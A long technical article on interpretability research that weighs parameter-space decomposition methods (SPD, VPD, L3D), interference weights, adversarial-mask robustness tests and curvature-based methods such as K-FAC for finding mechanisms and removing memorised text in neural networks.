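The same neuron can also detect "Los Angeles". On "New Orleans" its input is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so it stays off, and removing either piece changes nothing. But if the neuron detects "New Zealand" as well as "New York", each piece contributes 1 on "New Orleans", and the neuron wrongly outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Removing either piece switches it off, so by VPD's standard both pieces are important on an input that contains neither word pair.

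One component per pair can therefore work if the network keeps pairs that share a word on separate neurons, or uses enough neurons per pair that a few false activations do no harm. Splitting the matrix by single words would avoid the partial matches, as long as the words' directions don't overlap much. But every pair would then need two components, and no single component would represent a pair, which is the same difficulty as with Hänni and Mendel's ANDs.

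### When removing an input moves a neuron's threshold

Partial matches are one example of a more general problem. When several inputs feed one ReLU neuron, its response to each depends on the others. Heimersheim points out that removing the others shifts the point at which the neuron switches on, so a function that uses this neuron cannot work independently. He concludes that weight linearity would hold only if the weights were quite special.

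Take a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 0.5), and remove the weight from y:

| x | y | Output with both weights | Output without y's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

When y is 0.4, the neuron switches on once x passes 0.1. Without y's weight, x has to pass 0.5. In the second row, the neuron needs both inputs to switch on, so neither weight is enough alone. This is consistent with the removal test, because a correct decomposition would count both weights as important on that input. But one cannot describe what the neuron does with x without mentioning y.

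This matters more the more often y is active. If y is nearly always 0.4, it acts like part of the bias, and computing the function of x requires y's component on almost every input. If y is usually zero, the threshold for x usually stays at 0.5, and removing y's weight has no effect on those inputs, as in the first row.

The more inputs a neuron reads, the rarer each input has to be for it to usually be active alone. If a neuron reads 50 inputs and each is independently active 5% of the time, then when a given input is active, at least one other is too 92% of the time. If each is active only 0.1% of the time, this falls to about 5%.

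The last two rows show leakage, where y should be zero but picks up a little of another feature's signal. *Circuits in Superposition 2* calculates that the shifted threshold adds nothing to the leakage error already counted. Suppose a neuron should receive 0.2 and leakage lowers this by 0.3. The neuron outputs 0 instead of 0.2, so the error is 0.2, less than the disturbance of 0.3. If it should receive −0.1 and leakage adds 0.3, it outputs 0.2 instead of 0, and the error is again 0.2. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the threshold cannot amplify a disturbance, although many small disturbances can still add up.

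The calculation assumes the construction's usual conditions, such as idle circuits ignoring small inputs, and that different circuits' weights are uncorrelated. These conditions are special, as Heimersheim said they would have to be, but training might favor some of them. Linsefors trained small networks with one layer of computation and found that each circuit was confined to a few neurons only when she added noise to the inputs, to imitate the middle of a deeper network. She describes this as work in progress, and she trained on squared error, which she thinks is probably the wrong loss for encouraging superposition.

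Real networks also seem to use their thresholds differently from the construction. In GPT-2, about 20% of neurons are active at a time, far more than one would expect from the construction. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest that active neurons could suppress noise in pairs, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat below 0 and above 1. At x = 1.5 both neurons are on, so a disturbance of 0.2 that reaches both raises each by 0.2 and cancels out. Removing a component that feeds only one of them would change the result, so this kind of noise suppression limits how one can divide the weights.

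### Whether a whole matrix is an answer

Bushnaq thinks that leaving a matrix whole can be the correct result. The matrix 5I multiplies every activation by 5, and its four entries would be the same whether the plane held two features or a hundred. Splitting it into three pieces would describe the features that pass through the matrix rather than the matrix itself. The functions can still be separate in another matrix. If a network's input matrix splits by function, deleting one piece of it stops one function, even though the output matrix stays whole.

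The critic's position implies that this does not address the problem. Someone who wants to know how 50 neurons produce 100 results gets back a single block that the network needs on every input. The results still overlap inside that block, and one would have to go back to studying activations to tell them apart.

For 5I, Bushnaq's reading is hard to dispute, since no change to the matrix could single out one feature. The reading is less clearly right for the output matrix. A hundred patterns of activity in 50 neurons cannot be linearly independent, so in general no change to the output matrix can delete one function and leave the other 99 exactly as they were. A change might still do so approximately, and how accurate it must be depends on how much error the later layers tolerate. If a matrix is left whole, the functions also have to be identified from the matrices around it. Little is lost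 if those split cleanly, but a method that left most matrices whole would explain very little.

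## What interference does to the test of removing unused components

When a method splits a matrix, the removal test is the main check on the result. In a network that computes in superposition, even a correct decomposition could fail this test, because noise from the idle mechanisms cancels out only until a well-chosen subset of them is removed.

### Ten thousand small leaks

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 mechanisms are idle on some input, and each adds either 0.001 or −0.001 to an output that should be 1. If the signs are random, these contributions typically total about 0.1 in size, because random errors grow only with the square root of their number (√10,000 × 0.001). Removing all 10,000 mechanisms then changes the output by about 0.1. But an adversary could remove only the mechanisms that subtract and keep the 5,000 or so that add. The remaining contributions would total about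 5 (5,000 × 0.001), five times the correct output.

Random removal would almost never reveal this, because scaling each idle mechanism by a random factor between 0 and 1 typically moves the output by only about 0.06. The decomposition would therefore pass SPD's test but fail an unlimited version of VPD's, even though we have assumed that all its components are correct.

Smaller leaks don't solve the problem if there are more of them. A million leaks of 0.0001 also add up to about 0.1 when all are present, but an adversary could raise their total to 50.

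VPD could protect the output by marking more components as important, because the adversary cannot remove those. To limit the damage to 0.5 in the first example, VPD would have to mark about 9,000 of the 10,000 idle mechanisms as important. The decomposition would then be robust, but almost every component would count as necessary on an input that uses very few of them.

### How strict the test should be

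Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same problem in the appendix to their VPD paper, for theoretical networks that hold more circuits than neurons. They would like to count the idle circuits as unimportant, since the network isn't really using them, but an adversary free to choose the masks could keep only the noise of one sign. They conclude that requiring full robustness would rule out decompositions they regard as valid.

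Their solution is to look for systematic faults, where one choice of masks changes the output on many inputs when it shouldn't. In their example, an engineer tries to erase some of a model's knowledge of biology by removing components that matter only in biological texts. This selection is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text, and if it did, the edit would disrupt the model's output on that text alone. If the decomposition had a systematic fault, the same edit could disrupt the output on many texts that have nothing to do with biology.

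When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary keep each subcomponent's mask the same across a whole batch of texts. In the example with 10,000 leaks, sharing one set of masks among 128 inputs would cut the adversary's total from 5 to about 0.4, if each leak's sign varies independently from input to input.

That condition may not hold. Leaks come from overlapping directions, and each overlap always has the same sign, so inputs with the same active features produce the same leaks. If some feature is active on nearly every input, one set of masks could exploit its leaks on nearly every input. Sharing the masks makes exploiting noise harder but doesn't rule it out.

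Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest basing the answer on which combinations of components researchers might actually remove, and on which texts. A decomposition could therefore be robust enough for a planned edit but not for combining explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the network. They consider it unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations in this way.

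### Adversarial masks on a language model

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The test used a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each, and the adversary's search ran for different numbers of steps. The table shows the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
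| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the probability the masked model gives to the tokens the original model predicts is too low by a factor of about 2.3, on geometric average. At 3.84 the factor is about 46. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model does much worse than random guessing. Setting every decomposed weight matrix to zero produces a divergence of 67.2.

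All this damage comes from removing subcomponents that VPD had marked as wholly or partly unneeded. Random masks raise the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and clearly not robust to 160. At about 20 steps, the text the model generates is still not complete nonsense.

A longer search makes the test harder and also changes what it tests. The researchers advise taking smaller steps when taking more of them, so that the adversary can tune its masks more precisely. An adversary also needs that precision to exploit many small leaks, so noise should matter more towards the bottom of the table.

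### Six subcomponents or 150

The adversary also changes how complicated a single prediction appears. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. To find which subcomponents are responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and fitted new importances for this one prediction, making them as small as they could while the model still predicted "her". They did this once with the importances themselves as masks, and once with both random and adversarial masks.

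| Masks used in fitting | Subcomponents kept | "her" with importances as masks | "her" with random masks | "her" with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that "princess" is female forward to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The six also work when "lady" replaces "princess", but an adversary with only four search steps reduces the probability of "her" to almost nothing. Fitting with random masks alone kept 14 subcomponents, and the probability still fell below 0.0005.

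The six subcomponents predicted "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which was a warning sign. The researchers' explanation is that the six push the prediction towards "her" but don't suppress pathways that favor other words. In the whole model, some of the remaining subcomponents suppress those pathways, but an adversary can remove these subcomponents.

A second example gives better evidence that the adversary detects real dependence. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the outputs of the second attention layer at "v" from the whole model lowers this to 0.015. Removing the same outputs from the pruned set of subcomponents lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but leaves it at about 1 when the importances serve as masks. The pruned set therefore reproduces the whole model's dependence on these outputs only under adversarial masks.

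Some of the 150 subcomponents may not help to compute "her". Bushnaq and colleagues think each probably plays some role, because otherwise the fitting would have dropped it. But marking a subcomponent as important also stops the adversary from altering it, so the fitting could keep one only because its noise would be harmful in the wrong combination. The set of 150 is also incomplete, since adversarial masks lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

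### Two definitions of an interference weight

How much noise the idle parts of a trained network produce depends on its interference weights. Olah and colleagues at Anthropic consider two definitions of these. Under the first, interference is the difference between the network's connections and those it would have if its features didn't have to share space. Under the second, a connection is real if removing it alone raises the loss, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

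The pentagon shows how the definitions differ. By the first definition, its −0.81 connections are larger pieces of interference than its 0.31 connections. But when only one feature is active, the 0.31 connections do more harm. Ablating one corrects a false reading, whereas ablating a −0.81 connection changes nothing because the ReLU already removes the negative value.

Olah and colleagues twice trained a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, using different random starting points. The real connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In this model one can tell real connections from interference fairly well, because each feature only has to be copied.

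They then looked for a toy model in which this is harder, because they had seen large interference weights alongside real ones in a small language model. They replaced the copying task with a random sparse table of connections and put 128 features into 16 dimensions. The real and interference weights now covered much the same range of sizes, so ignoring small weights would not remove the interference. They had to search for this setting, though, and not all the properties they wanted lasted until training fully converged.

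Another of their toy models may explain why large interference weights arise. It had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets were never active together. Connections between the sets varied more than connections within them, and some were very large and negative. A connection between two features that never occur together does no harm, so training does little to keep it small.

Measuring every connection's effect on the loss takes too much compute for a large model, since ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues tried indicators that are easier to compute, such as how often a connection has any effect and how large its average effect is. These looked much more promising for keeping most of the total benefit than for keeping every real connection.

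They also considered recovering the real weights by compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a long list with few non-zero entries from a shorter list of sums. This would work only if each shared weight were the sum of the real weights, and they, like Heimersheim, have come to doubt that. If a network stores two features as opposite directions on one line and has to double both, a single weight of 2 doubles both, while the sum of the two real weights would be 4. The shared weight here is more like the maximum of the two than their sum.

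### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied the model's matrices together to get its virtual weights, the direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. There are about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters. The features came from a transcoder, but identifying tokens and outputs doesn't require one, so at least some of the connections don't depend on having found the right features.

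They gave each connection two scores. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when one removes it. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse, and is an estimate of the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it. For a connection of strength w from a token to an output, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

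where s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gives to the output. A strong connection to a very unlikely output has almost no effect. For example, on an input where the token is present, a connection of strength 2 to an output with a probability of 0.0001 contributes about 0.0002. A connection of strength 1 to an output with a probability of 0.2 contributes 0.08, or 400 times as much.

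When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the last step is to predict "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a word ending that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN", and ranking connections by effectiveness instead of strength moves "E" up to second place.

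Strength is not always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the strongest connections are to pieces of Chinese characters, and they are helpful. For a feature that responds to French word endings, some of the strongest are to Arabic script. Effectiveness also fails to separate the two kinds completely. Turner and colleagues found three ranges in a sample of 1,111 connections:

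- The least effective connections neither help nor harm.
- In the middle range, helpful and harmful connections are mixed.
- The most effective ones are all helpful, and the best of them exceeds any harmful one by a factor of ten or more.

### Whether the noise affects behaviour

On average, the harmful connections make little difference to the model. In a larger sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% were helpful on average and about 40% were harmful, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total benefit of the helpful connections was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised the model's loss, originally 3.38, by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

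These results don't show what an adversary could do. Turner and colleagues removed connections in order of effectiveness, regardless of the direction in which each one pushed the output. That resembles removing all 10,000 leaks in the invented example, which changed the output by 0.1. An adversary would remove only connections that push the output in the same direction, and it could choose them from hundreds of millions of weak ones.

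One of their cases does show two large contributions cancelling. A feature that responds to new lines in computer code gets its strongest positive input from connections that encode a word's position in the text. The same information arrives through attention with the opposite sign. As one contribution rises, the other falls by almost the same amount (the slope is −0.993), so their sum is nearly constant. Removing only one would disturb the feature at many positions. The cancellation recurs across texts, so a removal test should detect it. If two components can be removed together but not separately, VPD's rule counts both as important.

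Turner and colleagues point out that removing a single virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters, whereas every masked version of a VPD decomposition is a set of weights the network could have. They still expect similar interference in the output of APD and VPD. Any overlap between the direction one subcomponent writes and the direction a later one reads connects the two, whether or not the connection is useful.

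Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Such an input could make many leaks push in the same direction, much as an adversarial mask does by removing the leaks that push the other way. They think one can probably ignore interference when asking whether a model is aligned, or at least that it matters much less than the real weights, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

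### Poor optimisation or real overlap

VPD's failure after 160 steps could mean that it found the wrong components or misjudged their importance. Better training might fix either problem. Alternatively, the components could be right, and the adversary could be exploiting noise between mechanisms that really overlap. In that case, further training could make the decomposition robust only by marking more components as important.

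Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is achievable, and point to several weaknesses in their method:

- The adversary they trained against uses a fairly primitive search.
- The network that predicts importance has a simple design for such a hard task.
- Importance is nearly all-or-nothing, although in reality subcomponents matter to different degrees. Thousands of small but genuine contributions that VPD rounds down to zero would add up under an adversary just as noise does.
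- VPD groups subcomponents into full components only after training, so an adversary can remove half of a component and keep the other half. This makes the test stricter than it needs to be.

The shared masks are some evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation. If the signs of the leaks varied freely from text to text, a single set of masks could do little damage across 128 texts. A divergence of 25 or 40 therefore suggests a recurring cause, which could be a fault in the decomposition or leaks whose signs stay the same because the same features are active in every text. Testing the masks on new texts would show whether they had merely been tuned to the batch, but wouldn't distinguish between these two causes.

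A better test would use a network whose correct decomposition is known. Researchers could build a network by hand with more circuits than neurons and run the same adversarial search on its correct decomposition. If that decomposition also collapsed after 160 steps, VPD's collapse would not be evidence of a mistake. If only VPD's decomposition of the same network collapsed, the optimisation would be at fault.

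Nobody knows the correct decomposition of a language model, but one could train VPD against increasingly strong adversaries and count the subcomponents it marks as important, which is about 205 per token in the published decomposition. If robustness improved a great deal while the count stayed near 205, poor optimisation would explain most of the failure. If the count had to rise steeply with every gain in robustness, the likelier explanation would be overlap, or many small contributions that the network really uses. Limiting how many subcomponents the adversary may remove would help show whether the damage comes from a few large faults or many small effects. In the invented example, removing the worst 100 leaks shifts the output by only 0.1, so if removing 100 subcomponents wrecked the model's predictions, small leaks of that kind could not be the cause.

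## Whether curvature can separate overlapping mechanisms

SPD and VPD start with candidate components, remove some of them, and adjust the candidates when the output changes. Researchers might find mechanisms more quickly by using curvature, which means measuring how a trained network responds to small changes in its weights and looking for mechanisms in the pattern of responses. Some have used curvature to find directions in the weights, and others to group subcomponents that a decomposition has already found.

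### The Hessian, the Fisher matrix and K-FAC

Once training has settled, the loss has almost no slope, so a small change δ to the weights changes the loss by about

ΔL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. Its diagonal entries give the curvature along single weights, and the other entries give the interactions between pairs of weights. Suppose that changing two weights by a and b raises the loss by a² + b² + ab. Changing either weight alone by 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.01, but changing both by 0.1 raises it by 0.03 rather than 0.02, because of the interaction term ab. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions that don't interact, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector.

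The Fisher matrix measures the change in the model's predictions instead of the change in its loss. For one input x it is

F(x) = average over y of ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ

Here p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to output y, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the average uses the model's own probabilities. *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (Matena and Raffel, 2023) uses the standard result that ½ δᵀF(x)δ approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after a change δ to the weights. Most researchers average F(x) over many inputs.

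Both matrices are far too large for real models. A model with 67 million weights would need a table of about 4.5 quadrillion entries. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each weight matrix separately and builds its part of the average Fisher matrix from two small tables:

F_W ≈ G ⊗ A, with A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ

Here a holds the activations entering the weight matrix, g is the gradient at its output, and ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies a full copy of A. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, K-FAC stores about ten million numbers, while the full curvature matrix has 5.6 trillion. Each eigenvector of the K-FAC approximation is a rank-one matrix that reads along an eigenvector of A and writes along an eigenvector of G. Its curvature is the product of their two eigenvalues. These eigenvectors have the same rank-one form as the subcomponents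 of SPD and VPD.

Weight directions that belong to separate mechanisms shouldn't interact. The interaction between two directions u and v is uᵀFv, which averages the product of their effects over all inputs. If u affects only predictions on French text and v affects only predictions on computer code, at least one effect is zero on every input, so the interaction is zero. In a network trained on squared error, the interaction is also zero if u and v change different outputs. This suggests looking for mechanisms among the eigenvectors of F, which don't interact with one another.

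### Two mechanisms sixty degrees apart

This reasoning fails when mechanisms overlap. Take a network with one output and two mechanisms, which it uses equally often but never on the same input. On inputs that use the first mechanism, the output changes fastest when the weights move along the unit direction u₁. On the other inputs, it changes fastest along u₂. Let these directions be 60 degrees apart:

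u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0.5, 0.866)

Leaving out constant factors, the curvature matrix is

u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ, with rows (1.25, 0.433) and (0.433, 0.75)

Its eigenvalues are 1 ± cos 60°, or 1.5 and 0.5. The eigenvectors point along u₁ + u₂, halfway between the mechanisms, and along u₁ − u₂. A unit step along the sum changes the output by 0.87 on both kinds of input. A unit step along the difference raises it by 0.5 on one kind and lowers it by 0.5 on the other. Anyone who took the eigenvectors for mechanisms would conclude that the network uses both eigenvectors on every input, when it uses only one mechanism at a time.

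Mechanisms at right angles can also be hard to find. If the network uses two such mechanisms equally, the curvature matrix is the identity. Both eigenvalues are 1, so any two perpendicular directions are valid eigenvectors, and the pair that software returns is arbitrary.

Unequal use helps recover one of the two mechanisms. If the network uses u₁ ten times as often as u₂, the leading eigenvector comes within three degrees of u₁. The other eigenvector must be perpendicular to the first, so it is about 33 degrees away from u₂. Eigenvectors match both mechanisms only if the mechanisms are at right angles and differ in curvature.

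The average doesn't even determine how many mechanisms there are. Three equally used directions 120 degrees apart have outer products that sum to 1.5 times the identity, and so do two perpendicular directions that the network uses 1.5 times as often.

K-FAC has the same problem in the pentagon, where SPD succeeded. With five features that are each active on 5% of inputs and spread evenly between 0 and 1, every diagonal entry of A for the matrix W is about 0.0167, and every other entry is about 0.0006. One eigenvector of A is therefore the sum of all five features, and the other four can be any directions perpendicular to it and to each other. SPD can use the fact that most features are absent from any one input, but A contains only averages over inputs, which show that the features are equally common and nearly independent.

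K-FAC also discards information about which input goes with which output. Suppose a matrix holds two mechanisms, each used on half the inputs. One reads v₁ and writes u₁, and the other reads v₂ and writes u₂, with v₁ orthogonal to v₂ and u₁ orthogonal to u₂. With unit activations and gradients, the true curvature is ½ along u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ, and zero along the false pairings u₁v₂ᵀ and u₂v₁ᵀ. K-FAC assigns ¼ to all four because it averages the activations and the gradients separately.

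### What single inputs reveal

Before averaging, the gradients still contain the information needed to separate the two true directions. In the 60-degree example, the gradient on any one input lies along either u₁ or u₂. Describing a gradient along u₁ takes both eigenvectors but only one of the true directions. In a search for directions that describe each gradient with as few components as possible, u₁ and u₂ would therefore score better than the eigenvectors, even though u₁ and u₂ are not at right angles.

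This works only if the network sometimes uses one mechanism without the other. If it always used both at equal strength, every gradient would lie along u₁ + u₂, and no analysis of the gradients could separate them.

Finding the directions isn't enough to remove one mechanism without affecting the other. Moving the weights along u₁ also changes the output on the second kind of input, half as fast. To keep that output unchanged, one has to move along (0.866, −0.5), which is perpendicular to u₂ and still changes the output on the first kind of input 87% as fast as moving along u₁ does. Such a direction exists whenever the mechanisms pass the independence test, but it becomes less effective as the angle between them shrinks, falling to 17% at ten degrees.

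Matena and Raffel keep a separate Fisher matrix for each input and approximate it as a sum of shared parts:

F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Each hⱼ is a direction in the weights, and Wᵢⱼ measures how strongly it contributes to the processing of input i. In the example, h₁ = u₁ and h₂ = u₂ fit every input's matrix exactly, but the eigenvectors don't, because u₁u₁ᵀ contains an interaction between them and the formula has no term for it.

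Earlier researchers clustered gradients, putting each input into one group. Matena and Raffel object that this assumes a single mechanism per input, whereas an ambiguous sentence may involve one for each possible continuation. The gradient for one predicted word also carries little information about mechanisms that favor other words, while the Fisher matrix covers all the predictions. They applied their method to a language model with 360 million parameters on four tasks, including sentiment analysis and trivia questions, and report that many of the resulting parts matched recognizable heuristics. Changing the weights along a part's direction selectively disrupted that part's role.

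### Local loss landscape decomposition

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) applies the preference for few pieces directly to the gradients. Its method, L3D, compares the network's output on each input with a reference output from another input chosen at random. An output can't be its own reference because its distance to itself is already at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. The gradient of the distance D to the reference shows which weights could move the output towards or away from it.

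L3D learns two tables. V_in turns each gradient into a score for every candidate subnetwork, and V_out turns the scores back into a gradient:

∇D ≈ V_out Λ V_in ∇D

Λ keeps the largest scores in a batch, 10% of them in all the experiments, and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the length of the unexplained part of the gradient relative to the length of the whole gradient. Each column of V_out is a subnetwork, a low-rank direction that can span several weight matrices.

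Unlike the components of APD, SPD and VPD, these subnetworks don't have to add up to the original weights. L3D is as likely to find a direction as its opposite. It therefore describes which changes to the weights matter on which inputs, without dividing up the weights.

On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, L3D found one subnetwork per feature, with directions almost parallel to the true ones. It left 19% of the gradient unexplained, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are active. Moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the output for its own feature and slightly affected the features that overlapped with it. Moving the weights far enough could switch a feature off.

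They regard that model as too easy because each weight serves only one feature, which also limits what SPD's success on it shows. So they built a network in which mechanisms share weights. It has ten inputs, five hidden dimensions and ten outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, with coefficients drawn at random between 0 and 3. Each input has its own weights into the hidden layer, but all inputs share the weights out of it.

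L3D found ten subnetworks, each dominated by one input, and left 6.4% of the gradient unexplained. Chrisman and colleagues then estimated the coefficients by multiplying the weights along each subnetwork's path, and these estimates accounted for 92% of the variation in the true coefficients. This is direct evidence that sparsity can separate mechanisms that are not at right angles in parameter space.

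This evidence concerns a fairly mild kind of overlap, though. Each mechanism has input weights that no other mechanism uses, like the columns of W_in in the network trained on the fourth power of the error. The functions are also linear, so the network doesn't have to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

Two further models varied the mechanisms. One had 30 inputs in groups of five that were always active together, so each group should form a single subnetwork of rank five. Given eight candidate subnetworks, L3D found one for each of the six groups and left the other two unused. Without spare candidates, training often got stuck. Subnetworks of rank one described the gradients nearly as well as those of rank five, which suggests that the method doesn't reliably identify a mechanism's true rank.

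The other model squared each of five inputs, using four hidden layers of ten neurons. L3D again found one subnetwork per input but left 32% of the gradient unexplained, partly because of a poor setting. Keeping 10% of the scores from five subnetworks allows only half a subnetwork per sample on average. Large steps along a subnetwork eventually changed other outputs too, but much less than the intended one. This model isn't short of neurons either, since it has ten per layer for five functions.

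Chrisman and colleagues also divided an attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 subnetworks. Many were easy to interpret, such as one that helps complete "Once upon" with "a", but the subnetworks left 40% of the gradient unexplained. They warn that gradients describe only small changes, and that a mechanism the network uses on every input may not fit a definition based on sparse use. They also suspect that the method depends on large networks having more weights than they need. Mechanisms packed more tightly might interfere too much for the method to work, although separating them would matter most in that case.

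### Weights that few inputs use

Averaged curvature is more useful for a coarser task, finding the weights that language models rely on to recite memorised text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) used K-FAC to do this.

Earlier studies had associated memorisation with high curvature. If a model has memorised a passage exactly, a small change to the relevant weights sharply raises the loss on that passage. Merullo and colleagues point out that averaging curvature over many inputs reverses this association, because the loss on each memorised passage is sensitive to changes along its own directions in weight space. A direction with a curvature of 100 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest has an average curvature of 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on half of all inputs and zero on the rest has an average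 of 0.5. Low average curvature therefore picks out weights that matter for few inputs.

They collected K-FAC's two tables from about 20 million tokens and rewrote each weight matrix in terms of K-FAC's eigenvectors. They kept the eigenvectors with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total curvature, and set the matrix's remaining coefficients to zero. They made this edit in layers 23 to 25 of the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open language model, changing two of the three matrices in each layer of neurons.

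The table shows how often the edited model still reproduced memorised text word for word. It includes two other methods, one that removes the smallest singular values and one called BalancedSubnet, which takes a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit to the 7B model | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
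|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

None of the methods had used the historical quotations. BalancedSubnet left most of them intact, whereas the K-FAC edit removed most of them, cutting recitation from 98.5% to 27.7% in the 1-billion-parameter version. Memorised passages must therefore share something that doesn't depend on their content.

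Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images. It could learn these labels only by memorising them. After a similar edit, it gave the memorised label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The edit affected other abilities to different degrees. The language model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74–86% on factual questions without a source and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on rarely mentioned facts. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming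 a country's largest city.

These results would be expected if curvature ranks weights by how many inputs need them, even if the eigenvectors aren't individual mechanisms. An extension of the 60-degree example shows this. Suppose two common mechanisms lie 60 degrees apart in one plane, and two mechanisms that are a hundred times rarer lie 60 degrees apart in a perpendicular plane. The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5 in the common plane, and 0.015 and 0.005 in the rare one. Curvature separates the planes perfectly but mixes the mechanisms within each. Deleting the rare plane removes both rare mechanisms and spares both common ones, but the eigenvectors can't be used to delete just one rare mechanism.

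The K-FAC edit also works on whole bands of the ranking. According to Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary of the study for general readers, the edit can be heavy-handed and may miss some memorised passages. Removing a single quotation would require a more precise method.

Singular values did almost as well as K-FAC on the larger language model without using curvature data, so that result isn't strong evidence for curvature in particular. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the quotations in the smaller model, where removing singular values left 39.6%, and in the image classifier, where K-FAC restored the true label for 58.9% of the mislabelled images. The researchers also needed known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. They acknowledge that the memorised text may return after further training, and that a rarely used direction could hold a precise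 mechanism for arithmetic instead of memorised sums.

### Shared directions during training

Other research uses "superposition" and "parameter space" together in a different sense. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers to add and multiply numbers modulo 97, and in some runs to add two squares as well. Such networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule, which is known as grokking.

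Xu recorded the weights throughout training and found that four to eight principal directions of their movement were enough to reconstruct the final solution, although the networks had over 300,000 weights. The tasks share these directions, whose span Xu calls a "superposition subspace in parameter space". Principal directions are eigenvectors of an average over training, so they have the same limits as averaged curvature. They show where the weights moved, but they don't assign one direction to addition and another to multiplication. Scaling all the weights up or down by 5% also destroyed the solutions. Describing a network with few directions therefore doesn't divide it into removable parts.

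### Grouping pieces already found

Curvature could also help with the more modest task of reassembling mechanisms that SPD and VPD have split into rank-one pieces. If the loss or output responds to certain pieces in related ways, one could combine them into a curvature group.

VPD's own clustering algorithm looks instead at when the network needs each piece. Bushnaq and colleagues start with every subcomponent in its own group and merge groups as long as this shortens the description of what the network uses:

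cost = Σᵢ sᵢ ( log₂ k + α rᵢ )

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ counts the text positions that need group i, and rᵢ is the group's total rank. The logarithm is the cost of naming a group, and the other term is the cost of describing what it contains. For two rank-one pieces that the network needs equally often, merging pays if

α < (c / (1 − c)) × ½ log₂ k

where c is the share of one piece's positions that also need the other. With α = 1 and 1,024 groups, merging pays once c exceeds one sixth. A larger α demands more co-activation. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their analysis, because they found most subcomponents interpretable on their own.

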